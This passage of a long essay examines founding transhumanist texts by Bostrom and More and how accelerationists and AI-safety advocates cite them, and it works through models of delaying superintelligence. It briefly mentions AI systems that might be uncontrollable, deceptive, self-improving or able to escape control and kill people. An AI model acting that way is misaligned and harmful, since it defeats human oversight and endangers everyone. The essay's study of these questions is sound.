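The Declaration began as *Transhumanist Principles 2.1* (Bostrom, 1998), a draft that Bostrom sent to the Extropians list on 27 March 1998. The draft's fifth clause briefly and fairly states both sides of the dispute. Bostrom wrote that it would be tragic if the benefits of technology failed to appear because of "ill-motivated technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions", and that it would "also be tragic if intelligent life went extinct" through a disaster or war involving advanced technologies.

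Bostrom did not rank these tragedies, but he wrote in another clause that people who are generally open to new technology have a better chance of turning it to their advantage than people who try to ban it. The word "unnecessary" allows that some prohibitions may be necessary, but the draft does not explain how to tell which ones.

Tom Morrow, the co-founder of *Extropy* magazine, objected to Bostrom's last clause, which described transhumanism as "politically neutral". Morrow argued that transhumanists "should condemn a political movement that bans, say, scientific research". He proposed saying only that transhumanism supports no particular politician, party or platform. Bostrom (1998) replied "Ok" and offered a new wording. On 8 April Bostrom (1998) announced that the document, by then called the Transhumanist Declaration, had reached a version that "will have to do for now".

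The board of Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist Association, adopted the present version of the declaration in March 2009. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 2009) lists reducing existential risks among the "urgent priorities" that deserve heavy funding. It also warns that realistic scenarios could lead to the loss of everything people value, and that "not all change is progress". It no longer mentions prohibition, having dropped both the earlier version's preference for openness over bans and its statement that needless prohibitions and extinction would each be tragic.

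The Transhumanist Declaration gives accelerationists less support than it gives safety advocates. One clause calls for careful thought about how to "reduce risks and expedite beneficial applications". Another supports wide personal choice over enhancement, including life extension and cryonics, but that freedom to change oneself doesn't extend to building any machine one likes. The strongest support for accelerationists is in the clause on existential risk, which also lists the preservation of life and health as an urgent priority. Someone who wants AI in order to cure diseases can cite that clause as fairly as someone who wants AI made safe.

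The Declaration names 22 authors for the 1998 text, including More, Vita-More, Sandberg, Bostrom, Morrow and Pearce. Of the four people who debated AI in January 2026, all but Yudkowsky are among them. The names are good evidence that future critics and future supporters of the AI safety movement could agree on one statement in 1998. Several other people and organisations have modified the text since then, so the names are poor evidence of who supported the later changes. They don't show, for example, that More wanted existential risk moved up the list.

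When the Declaration and the Principles disagree, the Declaration has the better claim to represent transhumanism as a whole. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Humanity Plus and the Transhumanist Declaration* calls it "the nearest thing transhumanism has to a shared creed". Many people, including Bostrom, commented on the Principles, but the document was More's, and he presented it as one brand of transhumanist thinking.

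### The Proactionary Principle, clause by clause

More wrote the Proactionary Principle after the Vital Progress Summit of 2004, at which Ray Kurzweil, Aubrey de Grey and Vita-More were among the keynote participants. He wanted a replacement for the precautionary principle, which in its strong form requires anyone who proposes a new activity to prove that it is safe. More, in *The Proactionary Principle*, began with seven clauses. By November 2005 More (2005) had ten, which amount to the following instructions:

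1. Guard the freedom to innovate. Anyone who proposes a restriction has to justify it.
2. Use objective methods. Decide by an explicit procedure, with disinterested experts, a devil's advocate and review panels.
3. Be comprehensive. Consider all reasonable options, including doing nothing, and count the opportunities lost by giving up a technology.
4. Be open. Consider everyone whom the decision might affect, and let them contribute.
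5. Simplify. Use methods no more complex than necessary.
6. Prioritise. Put threats to human and other intelligent life before threats to other species, immediate threats before distant ones, proven threats before hypothetical ones, and lasting harms before passing ones.
7. Apply measures proportionally. Consider a restriction only if the harm is both severe and significantly probable, allow for people's ability to adapt, and go no further than the harm warrants.
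8. Respect trade-offs. People value different things, so let them make their own choices where possible.
9. Treat natural and technological risks alike, and give full weight to a technology's benefits.
10. Renew and refresh. Arrange in advance for somebody to reconsider the decision once conditions may have changed.

Max More's Proactionary Principle allows restrictions, and he expected some to pass its test. Its clauses on proportion and renewal describe what a good restriction would look like. A pause on AI with a fixed scope and a review date would fit them better than a halt with no end date.

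The clause on objective methods is inconvenient for both camps. Max More wanted forecasters to state their procedure openly and let outsiders audit it. Neither Yudkowsky's near-certainty that everyone would die nor Verdon's estimate that the chance of an AI catastrophe is "zero or near zero" comes from such a procedure.

More asked people to give equal weight to the harms of acting and of not acting, but his burden of proof favours innovators. Those who want a restriction must prove their case, so the innovator goes ahead when the evidence is unclear. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, give a reason to be suspicious of this rule. They argue that how much knowledge people want before acting is likely to depend on what they stand to gain or lose. In their example, fossil fuel companies gain from acting early but do not bear all the harm from contamination, while other people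 would prefer to wait until they know more about the possible harm to their water.

More had partly anticipated this, since he wanted decision-makers to hear from everyone affected and to let people choose their own trade-offs. The clause on trade-offs works for a medicine, which a patient can decline, but it gives little help with superintelligence, because nobody can decline the risk from a system someone else builds.

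### What the Principle does with harms that cannot be undone

More had chemicals and crops in mind, and his examples include chlorine in drinking water, pesticides, genetically modified food and Alar, a chemical used on apples that was withdrawn in 1989 after a public outcry. If people misjudge one of these, survivors can treat the sick, compensate them and change the rules. In version 1.2 of *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), More therefore preferred "compensation and remediation instead of prohibition", and argued that people learn by acting as well as by planning.

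Neither remedy is available after an extinction. The ten clauses mention irreversible harm only once, at the end of the clause on priorities, where it is a reason for choosing one protective measure over another but does not shift the burden of proof. More chose not to give irreversible harm a special status. He explained that weaker versions of the precautionary principle apply only when the threatened damage is "serious or irreversible", and he rejected those versions too.

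The clause on proportion does more for safety advocates than the clause on priorities. It can be written as a rough formula. Suppose an activity would cause harm *S* with probability *p*, and people could adapt to a fraction *a* of that harm. The amount to weigh against its benefits is then about

*p* × *S* × (1 − *a*).

A chemical with a 50% chance of injuring 1,000 people would cause 500 expected injuries, but if doctors could cure nine-tenths of them, it would count as only 50. Extinction gets no such discount because nobody can adapt to it. With about eight billion people alive, even a 1% chance of extinction would count as 80 million deaths, not counting future generations.

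However, More added that a restriction deserves consideration only if the probability of harm is "significant", and he gave no figure. In Verdon's view, the danger from AI never reaches that threshold. The doctor on LessWrong who put the chance of catastrophe at 20% would surely say that it does, and would then have to weigh the danger against everything AI might cure. The Principle provides a structure for that argument, but people need their own forecast to reach an answer.

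The list of priorities can also produce contradictory advice. Extinction by AI ranks high because it would be lethal to humans and irreversible, but low because it is still hypothetical. Ageing is a proven harm that is killing people now. If More meant his criteria as a strict order, proven harms come before irreversible ones, and work on ageing takes priority over preventing extinction by AI. But he did not say the order was strict. He was helping officials choose between safety measures for ordinary products, so his criteria need not settle what to do about human extinction.

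More considered international control in 2006 but disliked it, warning that global regulation by the traditional agencies might impose the most restrictive policies on everybody. He suggested industry standards, self-regulation, published report cards and pressure from socially responsible investors instead. These measures can improve a company that fears for its reputation, but they would do much less to stop a single careless company from endangering the whole world, which is what worries safety advocates who want a treaty.

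### Bostrom's answer on whether to ban dangerous technologies

*The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003) directly addresses the question of bans. The World Transhumanist Association had adopted an earlier version in 2001, and nearly a hundred people from the association and the Extropy Institute contributed to it. Yudkowsky helped edit version 2.0. The FAQ therefore reflects the views of a wide range of transhumanists, including Yudkowsky, whom accelerationists now accuse of deserting the movement.

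Bostrom began with Bill Joy's proposal that researchers should give up robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and reported several replies. One was that a worldwide ban was unrealistic. Another was that the technologies had enormous benefits, and the poorest people might accept more risk to get them. A third was that a ban might increase the danger by delaying protective technologies and leaving those who obeyed it weaker than those who did not.

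These are all practical objections, not claims that a ban would violate a right to do research. Practical objections can lapse, and Bostrom noted that changes in international relations or surveillance technology may affect whether anyone can verify and enforce a ban. A transhumanist who accepted the FAQ in 2003 could therefore support a ban later without giving up a principle, if it had become enforceable and its benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

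Bostrom recommended differential development, with protective technologies coming before dangerous ones, rather than a blanket ban. Applying this to AI, he wrote that the systems of 2003 posed no existential threat and that the serious risk would come only as machines approached or passed human ability. He argued that people should then promote friendly AI and "prevent unfriendly or unreliable AI systems". He considered it of "paramount importance" that a superintelligence have human-friendly values.

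A safety advocate could agree with everything so far. But Bostrom also wrote that superintelligence "seems especially worth promoting", because it could help with many other dangers. He was thinking mainly of nanotechnology. For a time, someone might be able to build self-replicating machines that destroy the biosphere before anyone could defend against them. A superintelligence could shorten that period, so he thought it should preferably come first. He also saw a strong initial case for pursuing such risk-reducing technologies "as vigorously as possible".

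This is the best passage in the founding texts for an accelerationist who takes extinction seriously. But nobody has built the destructive nanomachines, so they are now a weaker reason to hurry. Someone who uses the argument today needs to name another danger that superintelligence would avert, such as engineered viruses, and show that this danger outweighs the danger from superintelligence itself.

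In the FAQ, an official guide to transhumanism, Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing because it could make "enforcement of necessary regulation more feasible". The FAQ also called it "unduly optimistic" to put the chance of an existential disaster below 20%. Sixteen years later, Bostrom's paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" helped to provoke bayeslord into starting e/acc. Surveillance, the paper's most unpopular theme, had already appeared in the FAQ, so the paper did not mark a late change of heart.

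Bostrom ended his answer with a rule of thumb that people should try to maximise the chance of an acceptable outcome. He reasoned that the benefits of technology could be so large that getting them at all matters more than getting them in the best possible form. In "Astronomical Waste", published the same year, he estimated the losses from delay. His rule puts safety before speed, but it would favour haste if delay raised the chance of disaster.

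### How the two camps read these texts

Few of the people who fight over transhumanism's legacy quote its founding texts. In the statements considered here, appeals to a remembered spirit are much more common. Thiel and Prisco relied on their memories of earlier years, while Verdon, bayeslord and Andreessen argued mainly from physics, economics and Nick Land. Fuller is an exception, because he held Bostrom to his own stronger version of the Proactionary Principle. On the other side, Yudkowsky derived transhumanism from a general rule about life and health, and he and Soares defended their love of technology in their own words. These are only some of the most prominent statements, so they are not evidence of how often each camp quotes the texts overall.

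The table pairs lines from the texts with what each camp's usual story leaves out.

| Text and date | Line that favours speed | Line that favours caution | What each camp's story leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| More, Extropian Principles 2.6, 1996 | "Forward! Upward! Outward!" | "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" | Accelerationists omit the caution. Safety advocates omit the scorn for "doomsday predictions". |
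| Bostrom, draft of the Declaration, March 1998 | "unnecessary prohibitions" would be tragic | It would "also be tragic" if intelligent life went extinct | Each camp omits the other's tragedy. |
| More, Extropian Principles 3.0, October 1998 | "Extropians therefore favor surging ahead" | "We do not pursue technological advance for its own sake" | Accelerationists omit the purpose of technology. Safety advocates omit the attack on "coercive central control". |
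| More, Principles of Extropy 3.11, 2003 | "Humans can surge ahead" | "radical in intent but cautious in approach" | Accelerationists omit that extropy is a metaphor. Safety advocates omit that coercion needs a justification in self-protection. |
| Bostrom, Transhumanist FAQ, 2003 | Superintelligence is "especially worth promoting" | Its human-friendly values are of "paramount importance" | Safety advocates omit the promotion. Accelerationists omit the condition. |
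| More, Proactionary Principle, November 2005 | The "burden of proof" is on those who want restrictions | Irreversible impacts have priority over transient ones | Accelerationists omit that severe and probable harms can justify limits. Safety advocates omit the burden of proof. |
| Baily and colleagues, Declaration, 2009 | "expedite beneficial applications" | Reducing existential risks is an urgent priority | Accelerationists omit the priority. Safety advocates omit that health has the same priority. |

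A summary can fairly leave out a line if including it would not change the conclusion. A writer at Econlib (2007), an economics website, met this standard. The writer reproduced More's criteria, including the priority for irreversible harms, and then argued that they all rest on opportunity cost, meaning that the progress people never see because they blocked a change is as real a loss as the damage they do see. More would have agreed, and a reader could check the emphasis against the text.

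The founding texts don't support accelerationists when they present transhumanism as a programme for speed. The sentence before "surging ahead", which they leave out, makes it a programme for speed with care. Safety advocates also misrepresent the early transhumanists if they describe them as people who put survival first and would naturally have accepted a halt. The 1998 draft and the FAQ show that early transhumanists worried about extinction but looked for almost any remedy other than a ban.

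Few people misquote the founding texts outright, mainly because few quote them. Loose paraphrase does more damage. For example, bayeslord described Bostrom as recommending a world government with universal surveillance, when Bostrom was discussing what might be needed under certain assumptions. The New Atlantis describes people in AI safety as following the precautionary principle, which Yudkowsky and Soares expressly reject. The description is wrong for the strong version of the principle, under which mere suspicion is enough to stop a technology, but closer to the truth for the weak version. Yudkowsky and Soares would still say that their case rests on a high probability of disaster.

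The word "proactive" doesn't always signal support for acceleration, though it sounds like an accelerationist's term and Fuller has used More's proactionary principle to argue for taking bigger risks. Bostrom wrote in "Transhumanist Values" that transhumanists take "a more proactive approach to technology policy", just after describing their hope of becoming posthuman through the "responsible use" of science. He used the word to mean acting with a future in view, which can include building safeguards as well as machines.

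### Which questions the texts can settle

The founding texts contradict Fuller's charge that existential risk is "un-transhumanist in spirit". More, Vita-More and Sandberg all commented on the 1998 draft in which Bostrom called extinction tragic. Five years later, the FAQ described transhumanists as recognising a "moral duty" to reduce existential risks. The people who wrote these sentences were transhumanists themselves, so the concern came from within the movement, even if they were mistaken about the dangers.

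The texts also give transhumanists reason to be wary of compulsion. More expressed suspicion of experts with coercive power in every full version of the Principles from 1996 to 2003, even as he retreated from his support for the free market. A safety advocate who wants governments to stop AI companies has to explain why AI is an exception. They could draw on the reference to self-protection and the FAQ's remarks on verifiable bans, but neither passage was written with a worldwide halt to AI in mind.

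The camps today disagree on a harder question, whether superintelligence is a powerful technology to develop with care, like others, or a special case that nobody should build yet. In 2003, More and Bostrom could not have settled it, because the answer depends on how AI systems turn out when trained and how likely they are to escape control. Two people can agree with everything in the Principles, the Declaration and the FAQ and still disagree on this question.

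More did not want anyone to treat his words as scripture. He wrote in 2000 that he saw the principles "as more like attractors than axioms", meaning ideas that pull in a common direction rather than rules from which conclusions follow. In version 3.0 of the Principles, he told extropians that no book or single principle could be the standard of truth, and that they should readily admit error. Under the Principles, Yudkowsky was free to change his mind about superintelligence, and an accelerationist is free to think the old warnings were overdone, but both should give reasons that other people can examine.

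## How each side counts the cost of delay

About 62 million people die each year, most of them from diseases of old age. A superintelligence that cured ageing could prevent many future deaths, but one that went wrong could kill everyone. Anyone deciding whether to build it now or wait has to weigh the certain deaths during a delay against the risk of that disaster. The result depends on how much safer the delay would make AI, and on whether people who do not exist yet count as much as people who do. Nick Bostrom has written papers that start from opposite answers to the second question.

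### Ten trillion lives a second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that an advanced civilisation could use the energy of the stars to support worthwhile lives, so every year before humans settle space wastes some of that energy. He tried to estimate how many lives the wasted energy could have supported.

The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom assumed that a civilisation could get 10⁴² computer operations a second out of each star, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷. On these figures, the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ simulated people at once. If each lives for roughly a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. He also made an estimate for readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, assuming ten billion biological humans around each star. By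 that estimate, delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives a second, over a thousand times the present population of the world.

Bostrom wrote that there appeared to be a utilitarian argument, based on maximizing total well-being, for "the greatest possible urgency of technological development", but he went on to say that "the true lesson is a different one."

Bostrom reasoned that galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people can realistically delay technology only by years or decades. A civilisation that could flourish for a billion years would lose 1% of its future to a delay of ten million years, and all of it to extinction. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years, and he concluded that utilitarians should put safety before speed whenever the two conflict.

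An accelerationist could quote the first half of Bostrom's essay accurately and still reverse its advice. Its subtitle is *The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development*, and Bostrom wrote that speeding up technology seems to do more for total value than almost anything else, but only to set up a conclusion he then rejected. Safety advocates tend to remember his advice but forget his admission that delay also loses a great deal of value. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste* notes that writers who use the phrase usually mean the loss from failing to expand into space, not the loss from expanding later.

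The figure of ten million years has limited use because it assumes that waiting is safe. A civilisation that postponed superintelligence for that long could die of something else first, such as an engineered plague. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed this background risk against the one-off risk of launching a superintelligence, and was surprised by how easily accepting a launch risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity.

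Others dispute the ethics. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that people can improve the distant future in many ways besides preventing a catastrophe, so reducing existential risk should not be their only priority. *The standard case for delaying AI* contends that the usual argument for delay looks utilitarian but rests on non-utilitarian ethical assumptions. The post concedes that a utilitarian could still consistently argue for delay, for example by claiming that the AIs people create would have no morally relevant experiences. That claim would be awkward for anyone who relies on Bostrom's larger estimate, because the people it counts would run on computers.

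### If only people alive now count

In the last part of the essay, Bostrom considered a "person-affecting" view, which holds that people's main duties are to those who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction is bad because it harms its victims, and the trillions of people who would never be born are not among them because they would never exist to be harmed.

If none of the six billion people then alive could live long enough to benefit from settling space, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. Bostrom called that a large disaster, but one comparable in scale to world poverty or disease. But he also thought there was at least a 1% chance of a breakthrough that would let some of them live for an extremely long time. A catastrophe could stop them from benefiting, and so could dying of old age before the breakthrough came. Someone who holds the person-affecting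 view has to balance these two risks, and Bostrom said this should lead them to emphasise speed.

Max More makes this kind of case for AI. In the January 2026 debate, according to Mindplex, he described the risks of *not* using advanced AI, which could help to prevent the "extinction" of every living person through ageing. "Extinction" is a fair word if only the living count, since ageing will kill all of them unless somebody stops it, but it is misleading if future generations count, because humanity continues through its children.

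The number of deaths is undisputed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives 170,000 a day from all causes. The futurist David Wood (2026), in *Removing the pressure to rush*, puts deaths from ageing at around 100,000 a day and says age-related diseases cause 70% of all deaths. In a year's delay, tens of millions of people would therefore die of conditions that a benevolent superintelligence might have cured.

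In a conversation with Prisco, More was less confident about that cure than he is in his argument. He doubted that current AI designs would lead to superintelligence or solve ageing in the near future. If the cure came 20 years after the launch, a year's delay would still cause deaths, but the people affected would die just before the later cure, after medical researchers had had 20 years to help them by other means.

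### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much a year's delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. Let *p*₀ be the chance that a superintelligence launched now would kill everyone, *p*₁ the chance if it is launched a year later, and *m* the share of people who die during that year. Bostrom's daily figure comes to about 62 million deaths a year among 8.2 billion people, so *m* is about 0.75%.

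Suppose the aim is for as many as possible of the people alive today to reach a world without ageing. If the launch happens now, a share 1 − *p*₀ of them can expect to get there. If it happens in a year, 1 − *m* will still be alive, and 1 − *p*₁ of those can expect to get there. Delay is better if

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *m*) > 1 − *p*₀.

With *p*₀ at 20%, *p*₁ must fall below about 19.4%. About 62 million people would die during the wait, but a launch now would have given each of them only an 80% chance of surviving, so the expected loss is about 49 million. Reducing the risk by 0.6 of a percentage point saves roughly the same number.

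The reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay gets smaller as the risk grows, because a launch now would save fewer people. If the risk is 90%, lowering it by less than a tenth of a percentage point is enough. If it is below 0.75%, even eliminating it is not enough, since more people would die during the year than a launch now could be expected to kill. So if Guillaume Verdon is right that the risk is near zero, he is right to reject even a short delay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks the risk is very high, only has to believe that a year of work would reduce it slightly to justify waiting.

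Someone who cares mainly about humanity's whole future can use the same formula, with *m* as the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity during the delay. The table sets this at 0.1% for illustration and shows how far a 20% risk from AI must fall for a delay to be worthwhile.

| Length of delay | If only people alive now count (0.75% die each year) | If humanity's survival counts (0.1% yearly chance of another extinction) |
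|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Below 19.4% | Below 19.9% |
| 10 years | Below 13.7% | Below 19.2% |
| 20 years | Below 7.0% | Below 18.4% |
| 30 years | No improvement is enough | Below 17.6% |

The two moral views barely differ over a one-year delay but differ widely over a thirty-year one. The middle column also understates the harm of long delays, because people alive today will die at a faster rate as they grow older.

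The example depends on three assumptions:

- **AI ends ageing.** If it might fail to, or if other medicine would succeed anyway, people who die during the wait lose less, and delay looks better. The same is true if AI cures age-related diseases but not the other causes of death. With *m* reduced to 70% of its value, *p*₁ need only fall below about 19.6%.
- **Every survivor gains equally.** The people who die during a year's wait are mostly old or ill. If rejuvenation worked less well for them, or reached them late, they would have gained less from an early launch, and this favours delay. Giving extra moral weight to the worst off favours speed.
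- **The ordinary years that a catastrophe would cut short don't count.** In fact a catastrophe would take decades of normal life from most people, and waiting lets them enjoy another year first. Counting those years favours delay, slightly if success would bring centuries of life and strongly if it would bring only a few decades.

The calculation also depends on *p*₀, and estimates of it vary widely, partly because people combine probabilities differently. In a 2023 essay on "existential opportunity", More listed eight conditions, taken from the writer Rohit Krishnan, that would all have to hold for AI to destroy humanity. For example, the AI would have to be uncontrollable, deceptive and able to improve itself. If the conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance, the risk would be about 0.4%, too low to justify any delay on the simple count. If each had an 80% chance, the risk would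 be about 17%.

Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, objected that AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways, including design flaws, hacking and unforeseen interactions with other AIs, so one should add the probabilities of the different routes. More replied that he had been "uneasy" about multiplying probabilities. He still thought a list of obstacles mostly suited the scenario in which an AI kills everyone, but he accepted that adding makes sense for the full range of AI risks. He also denied wanting the benefits as fast as possible without safety measures, and pointed out that several of his own proposals would slow AI down compared with doing nothing.

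### Bostrom's calculations of 2026

In his 2026 working paper, Bostrom returned to the person-affecting view and worked it out in detail. He prefers to compare building superintelligence to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics of AI companies often do. The operation may kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will.

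His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

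which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. One reader on LessWrong pointed out that the same inequality would then justify killing 97% of humanity for certain to give each survivor 1,400 years, because that averages 42 years per person across the original population. Most people who would accept a dangerous operation for themselves would not accept this trade on behalf of everyone else, but average life expectancy does not distinguish between the two.

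The 97% figure is striking but settles little, because hardly anyone has to choose between now and never. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves want a superintelligence someday. Bostrom's next model therefore asks how long to wait. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. The best waiting time is

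*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The tables in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show what follows. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the wait is 9.4 years, and if it starts at 95%, 15.5 years. If it starts at 99% and never falls, the best choice is never to launch. So a person as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, who also thought that research was making steady progress, should want a long delay even if they cared only about people alive today.

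Very slow progress can shorten the wait because waiting longer would gain little, and very fast progress also shortens it because the work is soon finished.

Bostrom's best wait of eight months at 20% risk depends heavily on how he models death. He turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, more than three times the actual rate of 0.75%. At 2.5%, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from 20% to just below 18%, so a 10% improvement, which lowers it to exactly 18%, is slightly too small. Using 0.75% in his formula instead raises the best wait to about eleven years. That is too long, since today's population will die faster as it ages, but it shows that eight months is too short.

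Bostrom calculates that if people value future years less, discounting them by 3% a year, the wait at 20% grows from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait disappears. Giving priority to the worst off shortens the wait further, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and are less able to wait.

The refinement that matters most for policy is that, in many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to move quickly to an AI capable enough to become a superintelligence, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after such an AI exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help them.

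Under this advice, accelerationists would have to accept a pause and safety advocates would have to accept a race. Somebody would also have to be able to stop at the right moment. One reader called the plan the "Tokyo Drift strategy", after the film about skidding cars, because it involves accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. Bostrom himself says the leading developer is a few months ahead of its rivals, so it could not pause for long alone. Yudkowsky's objection to letting AI solve alignment applies here too, since the system may already be too dangerous by then.

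### A change of side or a change of question

Some readers thought the paper showed that Bostrom had changed his mind. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) called it "a striking evolution in his thinking". WIRED's interview with him, *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*, described it as quite a leap for a "doomer godfather" to suggest that a small chance of annihilation might be worth taking. On its assumptions, the paper defends accepting a much larger chance. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read the paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he is 65.

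Bostrom's older writings make a conversion less likely. His 2003 essay had already said that people who count only the living should emphasise speed, but must balance death from old age against the risk of a catastrophe. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) discussed the costs and benefits of speeding up or slowing down superintelligence. The 2026 paper answers at much greater length a question he had covered in a few paragraphs.

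He also told LessWrong readers discussing *Optimal timing for superintelligence* that he would not argue that the person-affecting view was correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thought it might deserve some weight in a "moral parliament", a way of making decisions that takes several ethical theories into account. He had worked out what followed from counting future people in earlier papers, including *Astronomical Waste*, and he saw value in examining each view separately.

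His critics there found this inadequate. One argued that the moral assumption decides the result, since anyone who ignores future generations and supposes that only AI can make people immortal will gamble on AI. The same critic said that living people do care about humanity's future, and pointed to rules for storing nuclear waste for hundreds of years. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens and often leave their successors with debt. Both are right about some of what people value, but a count of a parent's own remaining years leaves out her wish for her grandchildren to have a world to live in.

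Bostrom has changed his question more than his mind. The choice of question still affects the debate, because he originally planned to analyse the interests of future generations as well, then put that part aside and said it might never get done. He states the paper's limits, including that it supports no particular policy. Yet the surgery comparison appears in its conclusion without the condition that only living people count, so a reader who remembers only the comparison will miss the most important assumption. Careless readers of *Astronomical Waste* can make the opposite mistake, forgetting that the interests of future generations are a reason for safety.

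Accelerationists who want to use the 2026 paper also have to decide what they value. It suits More, who starts from the deaths of people alive today, much better than Verdon, who cares about civilisation's long-term growth. Someone with Verdon's goal should find the 2003 argument for safety more persuasive.

### Curing ageing without superintelligence

David Wood shares More's wish to end ageing but rejects the idea that the only choice is between superintelligence and death. In February 2026 he argued that biotechnology, helped by existing AI, could solve ageing without a superintelligence. He also thinks despair about ageing makes people more willing to take risks with AI, so visible progress in medicine would make them more careful.

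Wood is a part-time executive director of the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which is trying to show such progress in mice. Its researchers work with ordinary mice aged 18 months, which would live to about 30 months if untreated. They want to at least double the mice's remaining lifespan by combining treatments that repair different kinds of damage, for instance by clearing out worn-out cells. That would be like people aged 50 living to 110 on average instead of 80. The first project, from 2023 to 2025, combined four treatments, whose benefits added up but fell short of the target. A second project, now in a pilot phase, will use eight.

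This is early evidence for a large claim, and it comes from an article that asks for donations. Mice also age differently from humans, and Wood thinks success is more likely to come in a third project, by the end of 2030. Even in his hopeful scenario, routine treatments would not make older people at least ten years younger biologically until 2040. Many people alive today would die before such treatments could save them.

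But Wood's argument weakens the case for haste even without a complete cure. If medicine halved the death rate, the longest delay that could be worthwhile in the worked example, with a starting risk of 20%, would double from about 30 years to about 60. Bostrom agrees with the principle. He writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer superintelligence. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if advanced AI is still decades away, and notes that new medicines need long trials before they can lower death rates worldwide. One LessWrong reader complained that Bostrom treated this possibility as a side case and never estimated how likely it was. The missing estimate is a serious gap because the paper's case for urgency is based on the number of people dying every day.

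Cryonics could also reduce the harm of waiting, because people whose brains survive in storage may not be permanently lost. Max More, who prefers the word "biostasis", told Prisco that it should be "Plan A" for anyone interested in the future, because biological breakthroughs may come too late for their generation. This advice weakens his own argument for speed, at least for people who follow it.

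Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that current cryonics methods already preserve enough of the brain, but he says that few people have signed up over the decades, partly because they dislike the prospect of waking up cut off from the society they knew. Prisco has not signed up because he lacks the money. If cryonics organisations preserved half of all the people who died, and each had an even chance of revival, the effective value of *m* would fall by a quarter. They currently preserve so few people that *m* hardly changes.

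Someone with a cryonics contract has less to fear from a delay, but a catastrophe would also kill everyone who might have revived them.

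## Whether machines that replace humans would be the posthumans transhumanists wanted

The founding statement of effective accelerationism (e/acc) complicates the claim that the movement is transhumanism's heir. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and bayeslord distinguish e/acc from transhumanism by saying it has no special loyalty to biology. They predict that people will one day view an exclusive focus on transhumanism much as they now view the belief that the sun goes round the earth.

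As Torres objected, transhumanists had little loyalty to biology either. Minsky answered the title question of his 1994 magazine article, *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, with "Yes, as we engineer replacement bodies and brains using nanotechnology". In August 1998 Bostrom explained uploading to the Extropians mailing list by contrasting a person's memories and values with the "grey, cheesy lump inside your skull". The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology describes transhumanists as expecting a computational form of intelligence to surpass human intelligence.

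Verdon's history weakens the contrast further. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* he described his early outlook as partly transhumanist. The Notes call him a "post-humanist" instead, on the grounds that consciousness must move to non-biological substrates to spread to the stars. Many extropians in the 1990s would have agreed.

A real difference does appear in another e/acc text. Scott Alexander (2024), in *Should The Future Be Human?*, reproduces a Business Insider report that quotes a website promoting the movement: "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." Uploading gives up the biological human but is supposed to preserve the person by copying the structure of the mind. A transhumanist can therefore accept having no affinity for biological humans and still be horrified at having none for the structure of the human mind.

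### Transformation, coexistence and replacement

People use the word "posthuman" for the inhabitants of three different futures. In one, humans transform themselves, by uploading or other means. In another, AI minds live alongside both enhanced and unenhanced humans. In the third, AI replaces humans, who die out or are killed. Successionism is the view that this third future would be acceptable or good.

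Max More's Extropian Principles of 1998 mostly describe the transformation of humans. More expected people to "co-evolve with the products of our minds" and eventually to integrate intelligent technology into themselves in a "posthuman synthesis". He also called humanity "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence", which a successionist could quote in support of replacing humans. But he went on to write of "our move" to a posthuman condition, so he expected humans themselves to become posthuman.

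The Transhumanist Declaration, by Baily and colleagues, fits best with humans and AIs coexisting. It calls for every being that can feel to fare well, and its list runs from people and animals to "any future artificial intellects". That clause entitles artificial minds to good treatment but not to take over. Someone who tormented a conscious AI would violate it, and so would an AI that killed people.

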